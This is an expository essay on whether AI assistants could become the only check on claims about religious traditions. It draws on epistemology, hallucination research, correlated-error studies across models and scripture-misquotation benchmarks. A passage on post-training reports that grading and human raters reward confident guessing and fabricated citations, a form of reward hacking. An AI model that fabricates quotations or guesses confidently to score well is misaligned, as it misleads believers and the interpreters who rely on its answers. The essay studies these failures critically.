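# AI as the only remaining check on claims about a religious or cultural tradition

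## The argument and the kinds of claim it concerns

A religious or cultural tradition is a body of texts, teachings and practices that a community hands down and interprets. Most traditions have interpreters, people trained to say what the sources mean, such as muftis, rabbis, pastors, monks, translators and village elders. In the last few years, many people have begun to ask AI assistants about traditions. An assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, that answers users' questions using a large language model (a "model" for short), an AI system that produces text. A check on a claim is any person, text or procedure that can show the claim to be wrong. If a community's interpreters dwindle while its members keep asking questions, the model could become the only remaining check on claims about the tradition.

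Asking AI about religion is already widespread. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly; most are about Islam* (2026) reports an analysis by ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, which found that about 70 million requests a week concern religion. Of these, 45% concern Islam and 34% Christianity. Some 22 million a week concern religious texts, 16 million concern practices and holidays, and a similar number concern beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* notes that some of the requests could come from people learning about other faiths, so the figures are not a count of believers.

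### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a churchgoer's brother-in-law has lost his job and asked for a loan. The churchgoer asks an AI assistant whether "God helps those who help themselves" is in the Bible, what it means, and whether to turn him down. A full answer would make claims about a text, its interpretation and a new case. It would probably also mention that many Christians quote the saying, which is a claim about what practitioners do. Each of these four claims would take different evidence to disprove.

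The claim that "God helps those who help themselves" is in the Bible is textual, so a search can settle it. Bible Gateway's *Did You Know the Saying “God Helps Those Who Help Themselves” ...* (2017) explains that it is not there. The searcher has to allow for different translations and for different churches' lists of biblical books, but the text is finite and anyone who can read it can look, though few people do. Denison Forum's *The most dangerous belief in America today* (2011) recounts how Jay Carney, then the White House press secretary, attributed the saying to the Bible while explaining a remark by President Obama.

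The Bible could teach the idea without containing the words. Martin (2000), in *Christian Beliefs*, reported a survey by the Barna research group in which 53% of people believed that the Bible does teach it. Barna counted that belief as a mistake about doctrine. United Church of God's *Does God Help Those Who Help Themselves?* quotes a newspaper article on the survey, which said the saying violates the teaching "that only God determines a person's destiny." This is a dispute about interpretation, and it involves two claims that are easy to confuse. "Interpreters have rejected the saying" is a statement about the record, and a single respected commentary that defends the saying would be a counterexample. "The saying is unscriptural" is a judgement made inside the tradition, and only the kinds of argument that the tradition accepts can overturn it.

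The loan is a new case that no passage mentions. Islamic law has a formal procedure for such questions, in which a qualified scholar gives an answer (a fatwa) using the methods of Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh), which has several recognised schools. Some of these questions have answers that others can check step by step. *Islamic Large Language Models* (Mouhoub, 2026), a survey of the field, lists the steps in an inheritance case: identify the eligible relatives, apply the rules by which one heir excludes another, assign the fixed shares, distribute what is left and compute the fractions. A critic can refute the answer by finding a faulty step, such as one that leaves out an heir or uses a rule from the wrong school. The loan question has no such sequence of steps. To show that the assistant's answer is wrong, a critic must be able to say which principles apply and what the assistant left out,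 and two competent interpreters may still disagree.

Claims about practice are tested by observation. Barna's 53% is evidence about what Americans believed in 2000. No verse can refute it, but it doesn't show that the saying is in the Bible. When a custom has never been written down, its practitioners are the only evidence of it.

Mouhoub makes similar distinctions for Islamic material. An assistant has to tell a direct quotation from an interpretation, and a ruling that all schools share from one that belongs to a single school or remains in dispute. A test that suits one of these kinds of claim can be useless for another. Exact matching works for a short answer extracted from a passage, but it is little help in judging whether a legal opinion is sound.

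### How a model produces an answer

In pretraining, the first of two stages in building a model, developers adjust it until it assigns high probability to the kind of text found in a very large collection. To answer a question, the model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible continuations. It does not look up passages in a Bible or a law book unless developers add retrieval, a step that first fetches passages from a stored collection. This process makes the text fluent almost automatically but does not ensure that it is true. A fabricated statement, quotation or citation that a model presents as real is usually called a hallucination.

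Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that pretraining would produce errors even if the training text contained none. They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Then they imagine a sorting test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting any item to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$. The result is

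$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's own output that is wrong. $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of test items it sorts wrongly, and $\delta$ measures the overall error in its probabilities for the statements it accepts, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after pretraining. For many questions the wrong answers far outnumber the right ones (a birthday has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones), so the middle term is close to zero. The model then goes wrong at least about twice as often in writing as in sorting. It must sort badly wherever facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

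The result from Kalai and colleagues bears fairly directly on religious material, though they did not study it. A famous verse appears in the training text many thousands of times, while a minor jurist's opinion or one valley's mourning custom may appear once or never. If the result carries over, models will be least reliable on the material that the fewest people can check.

Developers then refine the model in a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions developers use to compare models, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs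 at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training then rewards the confidence. It is not settled how much of the problem these incentives explain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, the model's inability to retrieve a fact and its reward for not declining to answer, but do not separate them empirically.

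The resulting errors can be very specific. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the right title or year, and the wrong titles all sounded like real dissertations. In an article on Brewminate, Rabbi Josh Fixler says of a quotation that a chatbot attributed to the medieval Jewish scholar Maimonides, "as best I can tell, it made up that quote." His hedge matters because Maimonides wrote so much that even a trained reader finds it hard to be certain that a sentence appears nowhere in his work.

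### How traditions have checked claims

Communities dealt with false attributions long before computers. A hadith, a report of something Muhammad said or did, normally consists of a text and a chain naming the people who passed it on. Scholars grade the report partly by whether each transmitter was reliable and could have heard it from the person named as their source. A well-phrased, edifying report can therefore fail because of one weak link. This method depends on the chain being real, and Mouhoub warns that a model may fabricate the chain along with the saying.

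Bible translators have instead had scholars review each other's drafts. The rules for the translation that became the King James Version of 1611 divided the work among six companies. Each member of a company was to translate the same chapter alone, and the company would then meet to compare versions and agree on one. It would send each finished book to the other companies, and any objections they could not resolve between them would go to a general meeting. How strictly the companies followed these rules is uncertain, but the design gave scholars who could read the Hebrew or Greek several chances to catch one another's mistakes.

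Ordinary members of a tradition can also check claims about it. NationsUniversity's *Unbiblical Statements Christians Believe* (2015) presents the people of Berea in the Book of Acts as a model. They listened eagerly to Paul, then searched the scriptures daily to see whether his message was true. They could do this because they had the texts and could read them.

### A model as source and as checker

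An assistant can enter this system in two places. The first is as a source of claims, when someone asks it what a tradition holds. Illinois Baptist describes a pastor who was struggling to establish how the twelve apostles died and asked ChatGPT. He used the answer to work out what to look for in his own books, where he went to verify it.

An AI model acts as a checker when someone else makes the claim. A listener who hears a preacher cite "God helps those who help themselves" as scripture can ask an assistant whether it is. If the assistant correctly answers no, it has done in a few seconds the kind of check that the Bereans did. A model can fail by accepting a false quotation or by rejecting a genuine one. The second failure is easy to overlook, but it could turn a congregation against a preacher who quoted correctly.

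A model can be good at answering questions about a tradition and poor at checking claims about it, or the reverse, so evidence that its answers are reliable does not show that its verdicts are. For a community that is losing its interpreters, a model that only supplies claims adds to the claims that need checking. A good checker could take over some of the work that interpreters used to do, though how much this would help depends on whether its errors are independent of the errors it is supposed to catch.

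### The argument in numbered premises

The worry, together with the remedy that people usually attach to it, comes to this:

1. Members of a tradition come to rely on a model for claims about it.
2. The model is sometimes wrong.
3. Fewer people remain who can judge such claims without the model.
4. When nobody can, the model's errors go uncaught.
5. Assistants could prevent this, at acceptable cost, by keeping human interpreters involved.

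Therefore assistants should keep them involved.

Traffic figures are weak evidence for the first premise, since people can ask an assistant many questions and still take the important ones to a rabbi. The Christian Post also cites Barna research in which nearly half of practising Christians said they would trust AI with their spiritual growth. The same people wanted their pastors' guidance on how to use it, but only about 12% of pastors felt prepared to give it. Interpreters use assistants too. OpenAI has profiled Palka, a seminary-trained pastor in Washington who uses ChatGPT nearly every day, mostly when preparing sermons, but never asks it to write them. Religion Watch's *Is AI learning how to transform religion?* (2025) summarises a stronger claim by the political scientist François Mabille, who argues that the competence to interpret, once a monopoly of religious experts, is passing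 in part to a computational agent. The claim comes with no measurement of how far this shift has gone.

Few dispute the second premise, although error rates differ greatly between models and between kinds of claim. The third could mean that reliance on the model erodes expertise, or only that the model arrives while interpreters are disappearing for older reasons, such as emigration or the death of a language. The first four premises describe the same danger on either reading. The fifth is weaker on the second reading, because an assistant that sends people to interpreters can do little for a community whose last interpreter has died.

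How far the fourth premise holds depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can catch an invented Bible verse by searching the text, so textual errors can be found without an interpreter as long as somebody reads the language. Errors about interpretation and about new cases are much harder for untrained people to catch. Errors about practice can disappear, because if enough people follow a mistaken description of a custom, the description becomes accurate. Nobody who learned the custom from the model will notice that it changed.

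The fifth premise needs the most support. Mouhoub holds that scholars' oversight "is not optional for high-stakes religious guidance" and that assistants should not present themselves as muftis. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in The Christian Post, write that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth." Neither statement accounts for the burden of involving interpreters, which takes users' time, may reduce their privacy, and depends on interpreters being available and competent. The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the five, that no less burdensome remedy would work as well. For textual claims, a link to a searchable text might be enough.

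The argument is about a community in which nobody is able to check claims about the tradition, but much of the evidence people bring to it comes from communities that could check and don't. The 53% in Barna's survey lived in a country with plenty of Bibles and pastors, and AI had nothing to do with their mistake. A reminder or a link may quickly fix that sort of failure. Restoring a lost ability to check means training people for years, possibly with no one left to teach them. Failure to check can turn into inability if skills fade from disuse, but that has to be shown in each case.

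Full dependence, with no one left who can judge, is a limiting case that no documented community has reached. But the danger begins before that point. If members receive $N$ answers, a share $e$ of them are wrong, and people catch a share $c$ of the errors, then $N \cdot e \cdot (1-c)$ errors get through. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and the community catches four in five errors, which leaves 10 uncaught. If a much better model gives 10,000 answers, only 1% of them wrong, but the community catches just one error in five, 80 get through. Full dependence is the case where $c$ is zero. In real communities, a few elders or people using a pastor's books still catch some errors.

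## What makes a check independent

Several checks on a claim help only if they do not all go wrong together. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to confirm the time by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture cannot confirm the remembered time unless something outside memory can test it. Wittgenstein likens this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its report is true. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to something independent."

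Wittgenstein's example of checking a newspaper against a second copy comes from a discussion of whether a language could have meaning for only one person, but it applies to any claim that people check. If a smudge hides a digit in the first copy, the second will show it, but the second will also repeat the reporter's mistakes. So a check is independent only with respect to errors whose causes don't also affect the check.

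By this definition, two rabbis who studied under the same teacher are independent checks on each other's lapses of memory, but not on a passage their teacher misread, because both may repeat the misreading. A printed Bible is a good check on a model's quotations even though the model learned from Bibles, because misquotations usually come from the way the model generates text, which doesn't alter the printed page. The book fails as a check only where it contains the mistake itself, such as a translator's error in an edition the model also learned from.

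Nor does independence mean that two sources seldom agree. Two people who watched the same car crash will agree about most of it, because they both saw it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, works out when agreement counts as evidence. Suppose that one source, $X$, accepts a claim $H$, and then a second source, $Y$, accepts it too. By the rules of probability, $Y$'s agreement multiplies the odds that $H$ is true by

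$$\frac{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ true})}{P(Y \text{ agrees} \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ false})}$$

This ratio is how often $Y$ agrees with $X$ when $X$ is right, divided by how often $Y$ agrees when $X$ is wrong. Suppose $Y$ agrees 95% of the time when $X$ is right and 5% of the time when $X$ is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that $X$ is right by 19. If $Y$ instead agrees 50% of the time when $X$ is wrong, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.9. A guru's blind follower always agrees, so the ratio is 1 and the follower's opinion adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 40% of the time whether the guru is right or wrong.

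Goldman describes two ways for $Y$ to do better. $Y$ can bypass $X$, as a second eyewitness does. Or $Y$ can start from $X$'s reasons, look for objections that $X$ never considered, and agree only if those objections fail. A rabbi who has read an assistant's answer can therefore still be a check on the assistant by testing the answer against the book, but not by merely repeating it.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that opinions which are not independent add nothing, and argues that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. If followers chose their guru carefully, the size of the following is some evidence that the guru is reliable. Similarly, if millions of people compared several assistants and settled on one, their choice might show that it is generally good. But it would not show that the assistant is right about a particular line of a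 commentary, since hardly any of those people will have looked at that line.

### A reader who cannot read the source

Kli Yakar is an early-17th-century Hebrew commentary on the Torah by Rabbi Shlomo Ephraim of Luntschitz. According to eJewishPhilanthropy's *As AI spreads, Jewish groups grapple with what it means*, the first comprehensive English translation came out only recently. Suppose a reader who knows no Hebrew asks an assistant what the commentary says about a verse. What reason could the reader have to believe the answer?

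*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) defends this kind of reliance when the source is a human expert. People believe far more than they could investigate, so someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Hardwig concludes that a layperson can have good reasons to believe a claim just by having good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for it. But the layperson's reasons concern the expert's competence and add nothing to the evidence for the claim, so a chain of such appeals must end with someone who has the evidence. The chain is sound if the reader trusts a teacher, who trusts a rabbi, who has studied Kli Yakar in Hebrew. But if the rabbi got the answer from an AI assistant, none of the three people who believe it has read the passage.

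The chain may end with the model, which processed a great deal of Hebrew in training and may have retrieved the passage itself. But even if the model reads Hebrew as well as any scholar, the reader needs a reason to think so. Hardwig argues that a layperson may be able to spot an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but can rank experts only by consulting other experts. If nobody still reads Hebrew, the reader has nobody to ask. Losing human interpreters would then weaken the reader's grounds for trusting the model even if the model never made a mistake.

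Goldman is more hopeful about what a novice can do without help. He lists five kinds of evidence that can favour one expert over another: the arguments they give, agreement from further experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Any of these might help the reader choose between two human translators of Kli Yakar. When the only "expert" is a model, the reader can still use almost all of the evidence about interests and some of the evidence from credentials and track records, but little of the evidence from arguments or agreement among experts.

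The reader cannot judge most of the model's arguments directly, because they depend on what the Hebrew words mean. Goldman suggests judging experts indirectly, by watching them debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, the first probably knows more. But with only one model there is no opposing expert, and if the reader asks it to argue both sides, both arguments come from the same system. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of expertise, and models produce those almost automatically. The reader can still notice when an answer contradicts itself or gets a sum wrong.

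When AI is the only remaining check on claims about a tradition, other experts can no longer confirm them. Asking the model again, or asking a friend who uses the same assistant, adds no independent confirmation, much like checking a newspaper story against another copy of the same newspaper.

A model's credentials are its benchmark scores, which have some value as long as someone who could read the sources wrote the answer key. The scores also go out of date, because one version's score may not hold for the next. Sefaria, the online library that published the Kli Yakar translation, began the work with one version of Anthropic's Claude, and several newer versions had appeared by the time the translation made the news.

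Without knowing Hebrew, a reader can find out who built an assistant, who paid for it and whether it promotes one denomination. Goldman notes that this is often the easiest evidence for a novice to get. But a reader who knows that a source leans a certain way still doesn't know which of its sentences are wrong, and with no rival source to turn to, can only become more cautious. Goldman adds that a bias running through a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect.

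Goldman trusts track records more than any other evidence. Few people today can calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things earns the trust of people who could not have made the prediction. Claims about quotations can sometimes be checked this way, but claims about what a commentator meant mostly can't, because no later event settles them. And a good record on famous verses is weak evidence of accuracy on obscure commentaries, where models are probably less reliable.

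### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* offers a general explanation of why track records work for mechanics and not for interpreters. A field is a "cognitive island" if it has no test of expertise whose results an outsider can judge, and no links to another field that has such a test. Only someone who is already an expert in such a field can recognise another expert. Particle physics meets only the first condition. Most people cannot tell good particle physics from nonsense, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

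Nguyen's main candidates for islands are morality and aesthetics, and he does not discuss scripture. Claims about a tradition seem to vary in how isolated they are. Translation from a living language is fairly well connected to the rest of the world. Our reader could have the assistant translate a letter from an Israeli friend and then ask the friend whether the translation is right. If it is, that is some evidence, though not much, that the assistant can translate 17th-century rabbinic Hebrew. Even this check is unavailable for a language that nobody speaks. Whether a commentary reads its verse well, or what religious law requires in a new case, looks much more like an island.

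Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on a cognitive island, a subject where recognising an expert takes expertise, because anyone who can recognise an expert doesn't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people know enough to recognise some expertise and still need advice. Trained musicians, for example, constantly ask other musicians for advice. They can tell that someone hears more than they do because they hear a detail once that person points it out. Similarly, a reader with two years of Hebrew may be unable to translate Kli Yakar alone but can follow an explanation of a difficult sentence and see whether it fits the words. A community's ability to check a model therefore depends on its partly trained members as well as its experts.

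But Nguyen also points out that people on an island choose their experts using their own judgement, so if that judgement is badly wrong, they choose bad experts, who make it worse. He calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen without laziness or ill will. Suppose the half-trained reader learned Hebrew from a model that consistently misexplains one construction, then meets two rabbis, one of whom makes the same mistake. The reader will think better of that rabbi and sincerely believe that the other, who could have been a good independent check, is the one in error.

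Nguyen also borrows the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's point that silence can be evidence. A person can know that no meteor hit a major city yesterday, because someone would have mentioned it. People similarly rely on their friends to tell them when they behave badly. This works only if somebody would have noticed. In a community with several Hebrew readers, a lack of objections to an explanation of Kli Yakar counts in its favour. Once those readers have gone, nobody will object to any explanation, but the silence will seem just as reassuring to the remaining members.

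### How many errors survive

A simple model shows how much independence matters. Suppose that a source makes errors at a rate $e$, and that each of $k$ checkers catches any given error with probability $d$, independently of the others. The share of all claims that are wrong and that no checker catches is

$$e(1-d)^k$$

The numbers that follow are illustrative. If the source is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 claims contain 100 errors. If each checker catches 80% of errors, the first catches 80 and leaves 20. The second catches 16 of those and leaves 4, or 0.4% of all claims.

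Now suppose that the checkers learned the tradition from the source itself and picked up a fraction $s$ of its errors. They accept those errors as correct, and can catch only the rest. What survives is

$$e\,[\,s + (1-s)(1-d)^k\,]$$

If the checkers share half of the source's errors, they miss those 50 of the 100, along with 2 of the other 50. The 52 missed errors are 5.2% of all claims, 13 times as many as before. The table compares this with other arrangements.

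| Checkers | Uncaught errors in 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| One independent checker | 20 |
| Two independent checkers | 4 |
| Two checkers who share half the source's errors | 52 |
| Ten checkers who share half the source's errors | 50 |
| Two who share half the errors, plus one independent checker | about 10 |
| Any number of checkers who share all the errors | 100 |

One independent checker does better here than ten who share half of the source's errors. Adding more checkers like those ten can never bring the total below $e \cdot s$, the errors they all share. A community with several people trained mainly by a model would gain far more from one scholar trained elsewhere than from another person trained the same way.

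Shared errors also make the checking look better than it is. Suppose two checkers share half of the source's 100 errors, and each catches 40, including 32 that both catch. Each has found 80% of what the other found. An observer who had only their lists would naturally infer that each catches 80% of all the errors, that there were about 50 errors in total, and that the pair missed two. In fact they missed 52. If the checkers share every error, they never object, and the observer can't distinguish this from a source that is always right.

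The formula leaves out false alarms, where a checker rejects a correct claim, and assumes that the community corrects whatever the checkers catch. It also assumes that all unshared errors are equally easy to find. But some errors are hard for everybody, so even checkers who have never met will tend to miss the same ones, which has the same effect as a larger $s$.

### Whether a second model is an independent check

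An easy remedy would be to ask another company's model. How well this works depends on how often different models make the same mistake. Several groups have measured this, though none used religious texts.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of several hundred models to thousands of multiple-choice exam questions. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. This suggests that as models improve, their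 errors become rarer but harder to catch by comparing models.

The fraction $s$ in the formula above is lower than 60%, because a second model often gets right what the first got wrong. Suppose the second model also errs on half of the questions the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. It then repeats 30% of the first model's errors. If the first model's error rate is 10%, at least 3% of its answers would be uncaught errors, however good the second model was at spotting the rest.

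Of these tests, the closest parallel to religious law is one on a secular legal system. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, perhaps partly because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but nobody could have told which model it was without already knowing the law. A novice has the same problem when choosing between experts.

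Other researchers have studied errors of quantity. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 (a correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that the errors rise and fall in perfect step). Among human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unknown quantities. A standard formula converts a correlation $r$ among $n$ answers into an equivalent number of independent ones:

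$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Thirty answers from thirty different small models are worth about 1.65 independent answers. Repeated answers from the same model correlate at 0.91, so thirty of those are worth about 1.1, which is close to Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the same newspaper to check that a story is true. At the correlations just given, thirty human forecasters would be worth between three and eight independent ones, so humans are also far from independent, though much more so than these models. The formula applies to averaging numbers, so it is only a rough guide to disputes about texts.

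A wrong answer key can make models seem to share a mistake, because every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. An audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5% of the questions as possible mistakes in the key, and removing them changed the average error per question by only about 5%. The problem could be much worse in tests about a religious tradition, where a key that follows one school will mark another school's correct answers as errors.

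Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available at the time. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the correlations between pairs predicted. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. People usually ask assistants open-ended questions, and when Chen posed graduate-level science questions in that form instead of as multiple choice, the share that every model failed rose to 12.7%.

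If all the models get a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can succeed. But they may get it wrong in different ways, and an assistant could treat their disagreement as a reason to decline to answer. A second model is therefore worth consulting. It can expose random slips and inventions peculiar to the first model, but it is a poor check on mistakes that both models learned from the same texts.

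### Sefaria's automated checkers

Mistakes that AI models share about Jewish texts could come from Sefaria, a library of 383 million words. eJewishPhilanthropy reports that AI programs are already training on it because it is the largest free digital library of Torah literature. Two models from rival companies may therefore have learned a commentary from the same digital page, along with any mistakes on it.

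Sefaria also uses models to produce new pages. For Kli Yakar, Claude 3.7 wrote the English draft and Rabbi Francis Nataf, a translation specialist at Sefaria, reviewed it line by line. The work took about a third of the 18 months a human translator would have needed. Nataf was a fully independent check because he could read the Hebrew and had not learned it from Claude. But if developers train later models on the published translation, those models may repeat any errors he missed and confidently confirm the translation to a reader who asks. There is also no older complete English version to compare it with.

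Sefaria is now investing in "automated checkers". One AI program translates a text, a second looks for inaccuracies, and a human editor makes corrections where the second program reports a problem. eJewishPhilanthropy gives no figures for how many errors the second program catches. The number of errors left also depends heavily on whether the editor reads the whole translation or only the flagged passages. Suppose a translation contains 100 errors, and the second program misses half of them because it makes the same mistakes, but catches 80% of the rest, or 40 errors. An editor who reads only the flagged passages never sees the other 60, so they stay in the translation. An editor who reads every line and independently catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 without the program's help and 12 with it.

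### Many communities using one model

Communities can also check each other. If a family moves to another city and finds that the congregation there explains a passage differently, at least one explanation may be wrong, and someone may look into it. If ten communities each have their own interpreter, who errs on 10% of questions independently of the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one interpreter is wrong on any given question, and another will almost certainly disagree. If all ten communities rely on one model with the same error rate, they are all wrong on the same 10% of questions and never disagree.

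Using several models would help less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Similarly, the leading models could all leave out a minority interpretation, and someone who asked several of them would conclude that it does not exist.

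The communities would also share the model's updates, and when a developer replaces the model, the answers can change everywhere on the same day. Human communities change their teaching at different times, so an innovation in one place stands out against the older teaching elsewhere. After an update there may be no such contrast, unless somebody kept the earlier answers or remembers the older teaching. The developer may not know that a change meant to improve something else has altered what the model reports about a minor school of law.

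A shared model also has an advantage over ten separate interpreters, who would have to be corrected one at a time. If one community still has a scholar who notices a mistake, and the developer fixes it, every other community gets the correction too, including those with no scholars of their own. This requires at least one capable person who checks the model without relying on it, and a developer who has a way to hear from that person and a reason to believe them.

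## How accurately models quote scripture and catch misquotations

Quotations are the easiest of an assistant's claims to check, because readers can search the text for the exact words. But reproducing those words isn't easy for a model. Like many churchgoers, a model may explain a psalm well and still get a few words wrong, so a misquotation is weak evidence that it misunderstands the passage. Misquotations are useful to study mainly because they are much easier to count than bad interpretations.

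### Why models alter, merge and invent verses

El Ganadi, in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, traces misquotations to the way developers train models to continue text plausibly. Psalm 23 shows how this can go wrong. It opens "The LORD is my shepherd; I shall not want" in the King James Version and "The LORD is my shepherd, I lack nothing" in the current New International Version. If a model has learned both, both influence which punctuation mark it puts after "shepherd" and which words follow. It could combine the New International Version's comma with the King James wording to produce "The LORD is my shepherd, I shall not want". That matches neither version but does match the Revised Standard Version, so whether it counts as a misquotation depends on which Bible the user asked for.

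Models invent quotations more easily when the material is obscure. A model that has never seen a particular hadith has still learned the style from thousands of others, so it can follow "The Prophet said" with a sentence that nobody transmitted. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* points out that a fabricated verse can read entirely naturally, which makes it hard to catch.

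A model can also cite the wrong verse for a real quotation. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025) records an answer that quoted "There is no compulsion in religion" as verse 2:62 of the Quran, when it is in 2:256. Another answer attributed "To you your religion, to me mine" to 29:46, which contains no such phrase, though the words closely resemble the last verse of chapter 109. A reader who looked up only the reference might wrongly conclude that the quotation is not in the Quran.

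Small slips add up over a long passage. If a model has a chance $q$ of getting each word wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a passage of $n$ words is exactly right is

$$(1-q)^n$$

If a model makes an average of one error per hundred words, it will quote a 25-word verse perfectly 78% of the time and a 100-word passage perfectly only 37% of the time. A model can therefore get nearly every word right and still often fail an exact-match test.

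### How often models misquote

Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025), in *IslamicEval 2025*, describe a competition on false quotations in Arabic. To build the test material, they asked six models 251 questions about Islam and told them to cite the Quran and hadith in their answers. Annotators trained in Islamic studies then marked every quotation as correct or incorrect, comparing the hadith with the six collections that Sunni Muslims treat as most authoritative.

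| Model | Quran verses quoted | Correct | Hadith quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9b, adapted for Arabic, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9b, adapted for Arabic | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

Every model did worse on hadith than on the Quran. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the hadith collections being larger and more varied than the Quran, which is short and standardised. The models also chose what to quote and presumably favoured familiar passages, so their scores on obscure ones could be even lower. However, the competition counted a wrong vowel mark as a mistake, so some of these errors would not change the meaning. All six models are small by current standards (the largest has 13 billion parameters,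 the numbers adjusted during training), so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best assistants of late 2026 would do.

Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026) at the International Islamic University Malaysia tested how often models could reproduce Quran verses exactly, in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*. Most small open-source models scored below 1%, and the best commercial ones reached 69%. The abstract reports scores by group and doesn't name the models. The team presented the work in November 2025, so the models are at least a year old.

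The most widely repeated figures for the Bible come from Bobby Gruenewald, founder and chief executive of the Bible app YouVersion. In The Christian Post's *AI's Bible misquotes range from 15% to 60%, YouVersion CEO says*, he says that even the best model misquotes the most popular versions at least 15% of the time, and that some models misquote scripture as much as 60% of the time. The article doesn't name the models or give a sample size, list of verses or scoring rule. It notes that some of the errors may be commas or minor changes of wording, which Gruenewald counts because "every word and punctuation is meaningful" in a translation.

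By the formula above, a model that makes about one slip in every 150 words would misquote 15% of 25-word verses, and one that makes about one in every 27 words would misquote 60%. These percentages are the same whether the slips are stray commas or missing "nots". Gruenewald's figures are therefore plausible as rates of inexact quotation, but they don't show how often models change a verse's meaning.

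In November 2026, Gruenewald was still worried that chatbots without guardrails could undo Bible translators' work for a generation, according to Christianity Today's *YouVersion's Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026). According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), a German report on the interview, YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for the accuracy of Bible quotations. A published benchmark would let outsiders see how many of the errors involve only commas.

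### How far retrieval solves the problem

In IslamicEval, retrieval raised Gemma-2-9b's share of correct verses from 65% to 82% and its share of correct hadith from 38% to 63%. But the model still wrote each quotation itself, so it could alter a passage it had just looked up or quote another from memory. It also quoted three times as many verses with retrieval, so the number of incorrect verses rose from about 190 to about 294, even though the error rate fell by almost half. The number of incorrect hadith fell from about 230 to 172.

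The remedy works better when the model has less opportunity to rewrite the text. In the second part of the Malaysian study, Alghifari and colleagues gave small models tools for querying a database of the Quran, and accuracy rose above 95%, a result they call preliminary. Small models had mostly scored below 1% from memory. Because these models are cheap and can run on local machines, the improvement also matters for communities with little money.

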